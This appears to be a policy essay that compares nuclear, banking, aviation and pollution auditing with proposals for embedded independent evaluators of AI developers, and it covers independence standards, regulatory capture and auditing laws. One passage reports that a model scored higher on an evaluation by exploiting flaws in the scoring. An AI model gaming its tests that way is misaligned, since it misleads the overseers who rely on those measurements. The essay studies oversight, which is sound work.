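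Inspectors' judgement still affects the results before they reach the matrix, because they normally document a problem as a finding only if they consider it "more than minor". King reports that the number of green findings differed between the NRC's regions, with the gap peaking in 2013, and that guidance and training on this threshold were among the reasons for a decline from 2015. The number of findings therefore partly depends on how strictly inspectors apply the threshold.

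Inspectors also choose "smart" samples, looking where a fault would be most dangerous. This helps them find serious faults in limited time, but it can't show how common faults are, because testing whether a rate exceeds its limit requires random samples. An AI auditor should take both kinds of sample and keep the results separate.

The NRC tells inspectors to leave tracking minor findings to the operator's own programme, although they may include these findings in a trend review every six months. This keeps inspectors' attention on important matters, but it also leaves the operator responsible for noticing when many small problems form a pattern, which is often the earliest warning.

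### Fewer inspection hours from 2025

The baseline programme took about 2,165 hours per site in 2000 and 2,012 hours a year before the latest changes. In March 2026 the commission approved a revision that, together with steps taken in 2025, cuts the hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). That leaves roughly 1,250 hours. Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, who take over some work from visiting specialists.

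King justifies the cuts by the industry's record. Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their level in the first five years of the process. The average number of findings worse than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014. These large improvements don't establish how much inspection a plant needs. Better equipment and maintenance explain part of them, as King acknowledges, and inspection may explain another part. We can't tell how much each contributed because there are no comparable plants that went uninspected.

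NRC staff proposed ending the separate procedure for verifying the indicators that operators report and moving its important elements into other inspections, because inspectors using it had found few violations. Operators might report accurately whether or not anyone checks, or they might do so because someone checks. An AI auditor that stopped comparing a developer's figures with the logs would face the same uncertainty.

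The commission went further than its staff in at least one area by deciding that the NRC will send an engineering team to each plant every three years instead of every year. The agency also expects the revised criteria to produce fewer findings of very low safety significance, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates*. A drop in these findings after 2026 therefore will not be evidence that plants have become safer.

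Security inspections are changing even more. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) describes a programme that needs about half the resources it did before. The NRC has tested guards with mock attacks since 1991. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that operators will now conduct these exercises while the agency observes, and that the agency will phase out the exercises it leads by 2028. An observer can judge how guards respond, but an operator that runs its own exercise has a reason to prefer an easy one. An AI developer that plants its own test violations has the same incentive.

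### Examiners inside large banks

Bank supervision gives outsiders similarly deep access, and Anthropic has used it as a comparison for its embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps resident teams at the largest of them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns dedicated teams to the large banks and holding companies it supervises. Examiners can read board papers, risk reports, loan files and internal audits, and they meet managers throughout the year.

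If examiners find a weakness, they usually start by issuing a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank fix it by a deadline. Supervisors can then move to a written agreement, a formal order or a fine, and they can remove managers. Banks fund much of this supervision through compulsory fees, so a bank can't dismiss its examiners by refusing to pay.

Most findings from bank examinations are secret, and a bank generally may not publish its examination report or rating, even if the rating is good. Secrecy encourages candour and avoids frightening depositors over a problem the bank can fix. It also prevents customers and investors from seeing that a supervisor has waited too long to act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes most of its safety findings and the colour-coded rating of each plant's performance indicators, but withholds security details.

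Some evidence suggests that bank supervision reduces risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared banks that ranked among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks in other districts that were not among the largest there. The top-ranked banks received more attention from supervisors and held less risky loan portfolios, without growing more slowly or earning less. The study measures extra attention of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether examiners have to be on site.

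### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch.

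The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant while the lid corroded. They couldn't see the damage, because boric acid deposits covered it and the equipment is inaccessible during operation. But there were other signs. Rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors, so staff changed them every day or two instead of monthly, and boric acid coated the plant's air coolers. An NRC task force concluded in September 2002 that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had inspected less and asked fewer questions because it regarded the operator as a good performer. The operator had also given the NRC inaccurate information, for which the agency proposed a $5.45 million fine in 2005.

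OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack were scattered in a similar way. An on-site evaluator doesn't solve this unless somebody also has the job of connecting such warnings.

The NRC made a second mistake at Davis-Besse when it let the plant keep running despite a known risk. After operators found cracked nozzles at other plants in 2001, the agency asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until its next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that the NRC had made the decision largely to reduce the operator's costs.

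The NRC responded by ordering regular examinations of reactor lids and adding checks for boric acid corrosion. There is some evidence that the examinations help. In 2010 technicians found cracked nozzles in Davis-Besse's replacement lid during a planned shutdown, before anything like the earlier damage occurred. The examinations use instruments on the metal itself, so they don't depend on a resident recognising a clue. In 2026 King's paper recommended spending fewer inspection hours on boric acid corrosion, citing survey data and the industry's performance.

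### Open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank saw many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time. The bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time of its failure, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021, supervisors had found serious weaknesses in its plans for a loss of deposits but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. In August 2022, they began preparing an agreement that would require the bank to fix its problems, but had not finished it when the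 bank failed. Barr blamed the bank's managers and board first, but also weaker rules and a supervisory culture that demanded too much evidence before acting.

The bank had repeatedly exceeded its internal limit on long-term interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds it held.

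A JPMorgan unit in London exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to a US Senate investigation, and lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank had introduced a new model that roughly halved one measure of the unit's risk. It told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) about the new model and about the breach of the limit on that measure, but the OCC, which had about 65 examiners at the bank, did not follow up at the time. When a developer changes how it measures compliance with a limit, an AI auditor should recalculate the results with the old method, and should treat a change made during a breach as a finding in itself.

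Banking has had some automatic responses, meant to prevent delay, since 1991. Under "prompt corrective action", regulators must restrict a bank more severely as its capital, which absorbs losses, falls below set levels. But GAO found in 2011 that capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank still met the official capital standards shortly before the run on it, so the rule did not apply.

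In 2024 GAO recommended clearer rules for when Federal Reserve examiners should escalate concerns, and asked Congress to consider triggers based on measures other than capital. There is little evidence yet on whether such triggers would work. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to focus more on material financial risks and less on processes and paperwork. That could speed up action on the most serious problems if examiners recognise them early. But at Silicon Valley Bank, weak processes were among the first signs of the financial risk.

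### Delegated certification of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. The agency lets approved manufacturers appoint staff to check designs on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, overseen by an FAA office of about 45. Delegation gives a regulator access to expertise it couldn't afford to hire, but the people who judge the product depend on its maker for their pay and promotion.

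The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general of the US transport department found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training requirements said they did not. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

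An inspector can raise a concern and still lack the power to have it addressed. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, though that problem did not cause either crash. Boeing's delegated staff were in an even weaker position. In a 2016 company survey that the investigators obtained, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

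Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now individually approves the company employees who act for it, the law bars managers from interfering with them, and the agency must review critical design features more closely before delegating their approval. A group of experts reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them. The month before, a fuselage panel had blown out of a new 737 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. This was a manufacturing failure, not a design failure, so it did not directly test the 2020 law. The FAA's head still called the agency's approach too hands-off and moved more inspectors into the factories. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some of the safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing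 and the agency's inspectors alternate weeks, so the FAA can compare two sets of results from the same factory.

### When inspectors grow close to the firm

An inspector who spends years in a firm may start to share its view of what is normal. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 2009 David Beim of Columbia University reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that supervisors deferred too much to banks. One person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of a posting.

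Familiarity seems to matter outside banking too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed almost 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. The researchers tried to account for the possibility that some factories had improved between visits. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state supervisors who take turns examining the same US banks on a schedule. Federal examiners downgraded ratings almost twice as often. The study attributed part of the difference to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and found no evidence that they were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank.

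The NRC tries to keep resident inspectors from growing too close to plant employees. It discourages them from attending social events with employees and requires them to disclose earlier relationships. *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Managers watch each inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable, and assess their objectivity, including whether they show hostility or favour. In 2025 the agency missed its target for residents' experience at other sites. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, blames the government shutdown and expects the result to recover.

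The main safeguard has become weaker. In September 2025, the commission approved raising the limit on a resident's time at one plant from seven years to ten because it had trouble filling the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) argued that forcing residents to move home every seven years made recruitment harder. The trade-off is real, since vacancies also reduce inspection, and seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025. But *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the memorandum recording the decision, calls for a later assessment of recruitment and retention and doesn't mention objectivity.

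A time limit on each posting also has little effect if the same inspector can return. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) examined a complaint about a resident inspector who had served at one plant and later at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. It found no breach of policy, but it found the rules inconsistent. A 2024 revision allowed several postings at the same plant, even without a break, while another rule kept the seven-year maximum.

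Capture can also happen far above the inspector. The same office found that in August 2019 NRC managers discussed fire-safety experiments with industry representatives at an undocumented meeting. The representatives asked the agency to stop the tests, and a manager stopped them that day. The NRC later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. A public record of the meeting might have prevented this, but rotating the resident inspectors would not have.

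The usual remedy for inspectors leaving to join a company they oversaw is a waiting period. In 2004, after the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank had taken a job there, Congress required senior examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they had recently overseen. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods both for auditors joining AI companies and for AI company staff becoming auditors. Neither the NRC's rules nor the bank examiners' waiting period has been tested in a controlled study. An AI company and its evaluators could run such a test cheaply by having a newcomer label a random sample of the resident evaluator's cases without seeing the earlier labels. If the resident's labels became more lenient each year relative to a newcomer's labels for the same actions, the resident's employer would know when to rotate them.

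### Powers that an invited contractor lacks

An on-site evaluator at the coding fleet's developer would be more useful attending planning meetings than reading more logs. At 150 actions a day, one person would review about 37,500 a year, or one in 3,500 of the fleet's actions. In a planning meeting, the evaluator could learn that the developer intends to switch to a cheaper model in week six, and ask for new tests before the switch. This is the best argument for putting evaluators on site, whoever employs them. If the developer refuses the tests, the outcome depends heavily on the evaluator's legal position.

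| | Nuclear resident | Bank examiner | Boeing employee acting for the FAA | Contractor invited by an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | NRC | Bank supervisor | Boeing | Outside organisation |
| Can the firm end the role? | No | No | It controls the person's job, within legal limits | Usually, unless the contract prevents it |
| Access | Guaranteed by regulation | Guaranteed by law | That of an employee with protected duties | Set by contract |
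| Publication | Most safety findings | Rare | Through the FAA | Set by contract |
| Power after a refusal | The NRC can order a shutdown | The supervisor can issue orders and fines | Can withhold approval and refer the matter to the FAA | None beyond the contract |

The NRC and the Federal Reserve had the powers in the first two columns and still acted too late at Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank, so their records don't support the claim that an invited evaluator with the same access would give equal protection. A contract can copy some of the arrangements, such as a private office, unannounced access to logs, fixed terms, and a pause that starts automatically when a finding stays open too long. It can also give the evaluator a right that bank examiners lack, to publish a finding while there is still time to act on it. If the developer switches models anyway and refuses to pause, a regulator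 with the NRC's powers could order the developer to stop, while a contracted evaluator could publish, resign or sue under the contract.

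## Who counts as an independent auditor

An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason not to report a breach. Outsiders can judge an auditor's independence by checking who appoints the auditor, who pays, what else the auditor sells to the developer, who owns shares in whom, how staff move between the two, who chooses the methods, and who controls the conclusions. Competence has to be judged separately, because an auditor with no ties to a developer can still measure the wrong thing.

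### Rules for accountants and for AI evaluators

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but under that law independent board members, rather than managers, appoint the auditor and set the fee. The auditor can't also keep the company's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit. The partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years. Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking one of the company's top financial jobs, or their firm loses the audit. Securities rules also bar auditors from owning the client's shares and from accepting fees that depend on the result.

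AI evaluators have written two sets of conditions for themselves, both through an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1, a standard and disclosure checklist for third-party evaluations, requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026, sets more detailed conditions for embedded evaluators. Under it, developers should not own or govern the evaluator's organisation, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that more than 200 researchers have signed the letter.

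Under the letter, developers may pay their evaluators, as long as the funding arrangements give evaluators confidence that they will keep their income after an unflattering finding. Several signatories work at specialist organisations such as METR and Transluce, and they have an interest in the condition on other business because it would exclude large consultancies that compete with them. But Congress imposed a similar condition on accountants after Enron, so it deserves to be judged on its merits.

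Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they propose standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to define their own measures instead of only confirming the company's.

Other fields set a threshold for financial dependence, usually 10% to 15% of an auditor's income from one client. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards once a listed client has supplied more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. UK rules set the threshold for listed clients at 10%.

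These benchmarks would produce odd results in AI. An evaluator with an income of $5 million that did one AAL-2 audit for $1 million would get 20% of its income from a single developer. To stay below 10%, it would need more than ten clients of that size, and only about a dozen companies have published a frontier safety framework. Accenture has a yearly revenue of about $70 billion. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If it paid Accenture all of that, or $200 million a year, it would account for about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. The small specialist would fail the benchmark and the consultancy would pass, even though the consultancy may hope for far more business from the same client.

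### Gaps in AEF-1

The AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. He contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

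His examples come from real evaluations. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic before its planned stock market listing was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Another METR employee had left OpenAI before working on a report that evaluated it. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later helped write a Transluce report that covered one of the company's models.

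Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bans only the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI, for example, could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose a rival's shareholding, but AEF-1 would not forbid this for that reason. US heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

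None of these cases shows that a tie changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks. Two of the gaps would be easy to close. The checklist could ask about the previous four years and any current job talks, and the ban on control could cover competitors. His objection about donors is harder to address, because AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. METR's supporters, for example, include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. A donor with AI shares has a much less direct connection to an audit than a client who pays for it, but readers can judge that connection only if they know about the shares.

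Even with these gaps, AEF-1 has brought useful facts into the open, including how little time one evaluator had to test a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a disclosure by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, though the standard could not get SecureBio more time.

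### Why competence needs its own test

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first measured the time horizon of the company's GPT-5.4 model at roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then read the model's work and found that it had completed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Without those tasks, the estimate fell to about six hours. If the developer had set a limit of eight hours, an evaluator who skipped the review would have reported a breach that had not happened.

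An evaluator can also make a model look weaker than it is. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's token budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An auditor limited to the smaller budget would have understated the model's ability, which is the error a developer close to its limit would prefer. A developer that controls an auditor's computing budget can therefore influence the result.

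OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report the claim they tested, the exact system, the budget and their checks for errors such as impossible tasks. These are sensible requirements, but the playbook doesn't cover payment or conflicts of interest. OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This makes technical sense because customers use the tool, but auditors need the freedom to go beyond it.

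Strict independence rules can make competent auditors harder to find. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably had contact with the companies. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, once led policy research at OpenAI. A permanent ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. A waiting period of a year or two is more practical, and former employees could audit other developers until it ends.

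An accreditation body could test competence directly by giving each applicant the same set of agent logs with planted violations. The share of violations an applicant found would be better evidence of skill than a list of previous clients.

### A trial of auditors whom plants no longer chose

The best evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from Gujarat, where the state requires many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared this arrangement with an alternative over two years at 473 plants, 233 of which were randomly assigned to the alternative.

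The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid them a flat fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit. In what the researchers called back-checks, independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the back-checks put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't be the only reason for the difference. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts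 at the dirtiest plants.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors whom a firm selects and pays can produce badly misleading reports, even when they have the skill to measure correctly. It doesn't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks, or the higher fee might have mattered most. An evaluator with a public reputation may behave better than a little-known firm that competes on price. On the other hand, smoke is easy to measure again, but judging an AI agent's actions involves discretion, which gives an auditor more room to be lenient.

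A second case comes from credit ratings. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its competitor Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose, which closed the gap. The study was not a randomised trial, but its findings point in the same direction in a very different business.

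### Payment in money and payment in access

The incentive can be written as a comparison. Suppose that:

- *V* is the value of the future work the auditor expects from the developer.
- *q* is the added chance of losing that work after reporting a breach.
- *d* is the chance that somebody exposes a false report.
- *L* is what the auditor loses if that happens.

An auditor who cared only about money would hide a breach whenever the expected loss from reporting it (*q* × *V*) is larger than the expected loss from hiding it (*d* × *L*). For example, an auditor might expect $1 million in future profit from a developer (*V*) and have a 50% chance of losing it by reporting the breach (*q*). Reporting then costs $500,000 on average. If exposure would cost the auditor $10 million (*L*) but has only a 2% chance of happening (*d*), hiding the breach costs $200,000 on average, so the auditor would hide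 it. Back-checks that raised the chance of exposure to 10% would increase that cost to $1 million. Random assignment reduces *q* to zero, because the developer can no longer choose whether the auditor returns.

An unpaid evaluator faces the same comparison if *V* includes access. NPR reports METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models, and its free use of companies' products, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Without access, METR could not do much of the work its donors support. Bak-Coleman makes a similar objection to AEF-1, which contains no safeguard against a developer's power over future access. A legal right of access would help more here than changing who pays.

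Several funding sources could replace direct payment. Donors can fund evaluators, as they do METR, but donations can dry up. Governments can employ evaluators, but those evaluators may face political pressure. A levy on developers could fill a central fund like the one in Gujarat, and would resemble the compulsory fees that support nuclear and bank supervision. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but no insurer would pay much to examine a danger its policy excludes. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on such alternatives.

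A levy could start small, with twelve developers each paying $1 million a year. That would fund roughly one AAL-2 audit per developer, and the amount is trivial for the largest companies. Someone other than the developers would have to choose the auditors, or the levy would change little.

### Five arrangements compared

The table applies the tests to five kinds of checker. "Unclear" means that the public descriptions of the arrangement leave the point open.

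| Test | METR | Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Goodfire at OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Developer's internal audit team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The developer invites; METR can refuse | Anthropic | OpenAI | The UK government, but developers grant access | The developer |
| Who pays? | Donors and some public money; developers give free tokens | Anthropic | Unclear | Taxpayers | The developer |
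| Other business with the developer | None reported | A joint business group | Sells tools to AI developers | The government has cooperation agreements with AI companies | Staff depend on one employer |
| Shares | Non-profit with no shareholders | Unclear | Anthropic invested in 2025; OpenAI discussed buying the company | None | Staff often own shares in the developer |
| Staff movement | Some former developer staff; one evaluator in job talks | Unclear | Team drawn partly from OpenAI | Some senior staff came from developers | Staff can move to other teams |
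| Choice of method | METR, within an agreed scope | Still under discussion in autumn 2026 | Goodfire's own platform, for an agreed purpose | The institute, within its access | The team, within limits set by managers or the board |
| Control of conclusions | METR approves the final text | Still under discussion in autumn 2026 | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers | The institute, within confidentiality terms | Managers or the board |
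| Competence | Strong on AI agents | Large staff with AI specialists | Strong on models' internal workings | Strong on cybersecurity and misuse | Best knowledge of the company's systems |

METR passes more of these tests than any other private organisation in the table. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It is weaker on access and personal ties. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people who work on its evaluations have close personal relationships with company employees. To its credit, METR disclosed these ties itself, and an evaluator that did not look for them could report far fewer.

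Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, has a weaker claim to independence. Anthropic named it in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, with about 30,000 Accenture professionals to be trained on its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). This other business would disqualify Accenture under the open letter's conditions. Much of it would probably also disqualify Accenture under the American rules for accountants, which bar an auditor from being in business with its client.

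Accenture has some advantages as an auditor because it can supply staff quickly and doesn't depend on Anthropic for a large share of its income. With thousands of clients, it would also suffer if it approved a company that then caused a disaster. Such a risk can matter, but it didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's misleading accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' funding and reporting are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

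Goodfire builds tools that analyse the internal workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI made Goodfire one of its four embedded assessors. SV Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among Goodfire's investors. Anthropic invested $1 million, or 2% of that round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays reporting by The Information.

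OpenAI's own approach to Goodfire matters more than that investment. In the summer of 2026, a senior OpenAI manager reportedly suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation, or doing business with it in some other way. The talks ended without a purchase because Goodfire's managers thought they could earn more over time by staying independent and selling to several AI developers. Goodfire therefore has good reasons to avoid upsetting OpenAI, a possible buyer and customer.

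Goodfire monitors OpenAI's training runs and finds faults in them, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* likens this to contract work, which is a fair description and also the best defence of the arrangement. OpenAI gets specialist help finding dangerous behaviour that its other monitors may miss, which could make its models safer. The work does not need to give outsiders an independent opinion, as long as nobody presents it as an audit.

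Government evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute don't need a developer's money and can handle secret information about threats. The institute's access to models is less secure. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that in autumn 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on giving the institute American models for early testing, so a foreign government had been able to stop its work on the most important systems. The British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that cover the use of AI in public services. An institute with its own legal status and a fixed budget would be better protected from ministers who want favourable findings.

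An internal audit team fails almost every test of independence, but it may be the only auditor on site when something goes wrong. It can read logs every hour without negotiating a contract. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes risk assessment as the job of internal teams, with third parties confirming claims or adding expertise where appropriate. This division of labour is reasonable for continuous monitoring, but it becomes a problem if the developer also decides when outside confirmation is appropriate. An internal team would have more protection if it reported to independent board members rather than to the head of research.

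Two auditors with different weaknesses can partly make up for each other. A donor-funded evaluator might hold back for fear of losing access and a government institute for political reasons, but a developer would find it harder to influence both. Two consultancies with similar contracts from the same developer would add much less. The open letter asks developers to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

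### What laws and agreements require

Most of the rules written so far concern developers' own monitoring or occasional outside checks.

| Text | Status | Who checks? | Does it require anything continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Law | The developer; the AI Office can also evaluate a model | The developer has to keep assessing risks; no outside audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer, with external evaluators | Self-monitoring after release; outside checks for each model |
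| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Auditors | No; audits are annual from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer, with state oversight | No continuous outside audit |
| California SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Private bodies approved by the state | Certifiers could withdraw approval; no set pace of checking |
| California AB 1405 | Bill introduced in 2025 | A state register of AI auditors | No; it regulates auditors rather than how often they check |
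| FRONTIER Act | Proposed US law | Independent organisations outside the developers | Supporters stress who verifies rather than how often |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The developer, with an outside auditor or evaluator | The company pledges to monitor; no pace for outside checks |

In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk has an ongoing duty to evaluate it, reduce the risks and track serious incidents, but Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of the developer's evaluation procedures. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to give external evaluators free access and to use independent ones, with some exceptions. One exception applies if a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, so a shortage of auditors weakens the commitment. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject, and the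 European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents its report on the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have.

Illinois has the most direct requirement, SB 315, which mandates annual third-party audits beginning in 2028. NPR overlooked it when reporting in autumn 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluations. An annual audit could catch poor record-keeping and broken promises, but it would be too slow for the coding fleet. If the fleet's developer changed models every six weeks, it might go through eight or nine versions between audits. Brundage and colleagues propose reviews after major changes, which a legislature could add to the annual audit.

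New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are more frequent than Illinois audits, but the developers write them themselves. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), by lawmakers behind three state laws, called the summer's incidents with AI agents a "warning shot".

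SB 813, as introduced, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits, which gives companies a strong incentive to take part. But if companies can choose among competing certifiers, the bill would recreate the problem in Gujarat, because the most lenient certifier may win the most business. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would give the public a way to report misconduct by auditors.

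A supportive article in Fortune (2026) argues that the federal FRONTIER Act would place oversight outside the developers and create a market for independent verification. A market would probably attract more auditors, but financial auditing already had a large market when Enron collapsed. The outcome would depend heavily on who chose the verifiers.

President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord doesn't define independence, set out how the reviews should work or provide any means of enforcement. The three outside arrangements in the table above (METR's, Faculty's and Goodfire's) could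 all plausibly count as compliance. ITPro reports that OpenAI has described its agreements with embedded assessors as support for its commitments under the accord.

### Too few auditors

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted laws on independent verification. METR, one of the best known, lists 25 technical staff on its website, not counting its leadership. Apollo Research's first assessment inside OpenAI takes six people four months and covers only some of the company's safety claims. Keeping a team of six at each of twelve developers all year would require 72 people, almost three times METR's listed technical staff.

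Funding is also limited. METR's first large grant, through the philanthropic Audacious Project, was about $17 million. If an AAL-3 audit costs $4 million a year, the grant would pay for a little over four years of auditing at one company. METR's current donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

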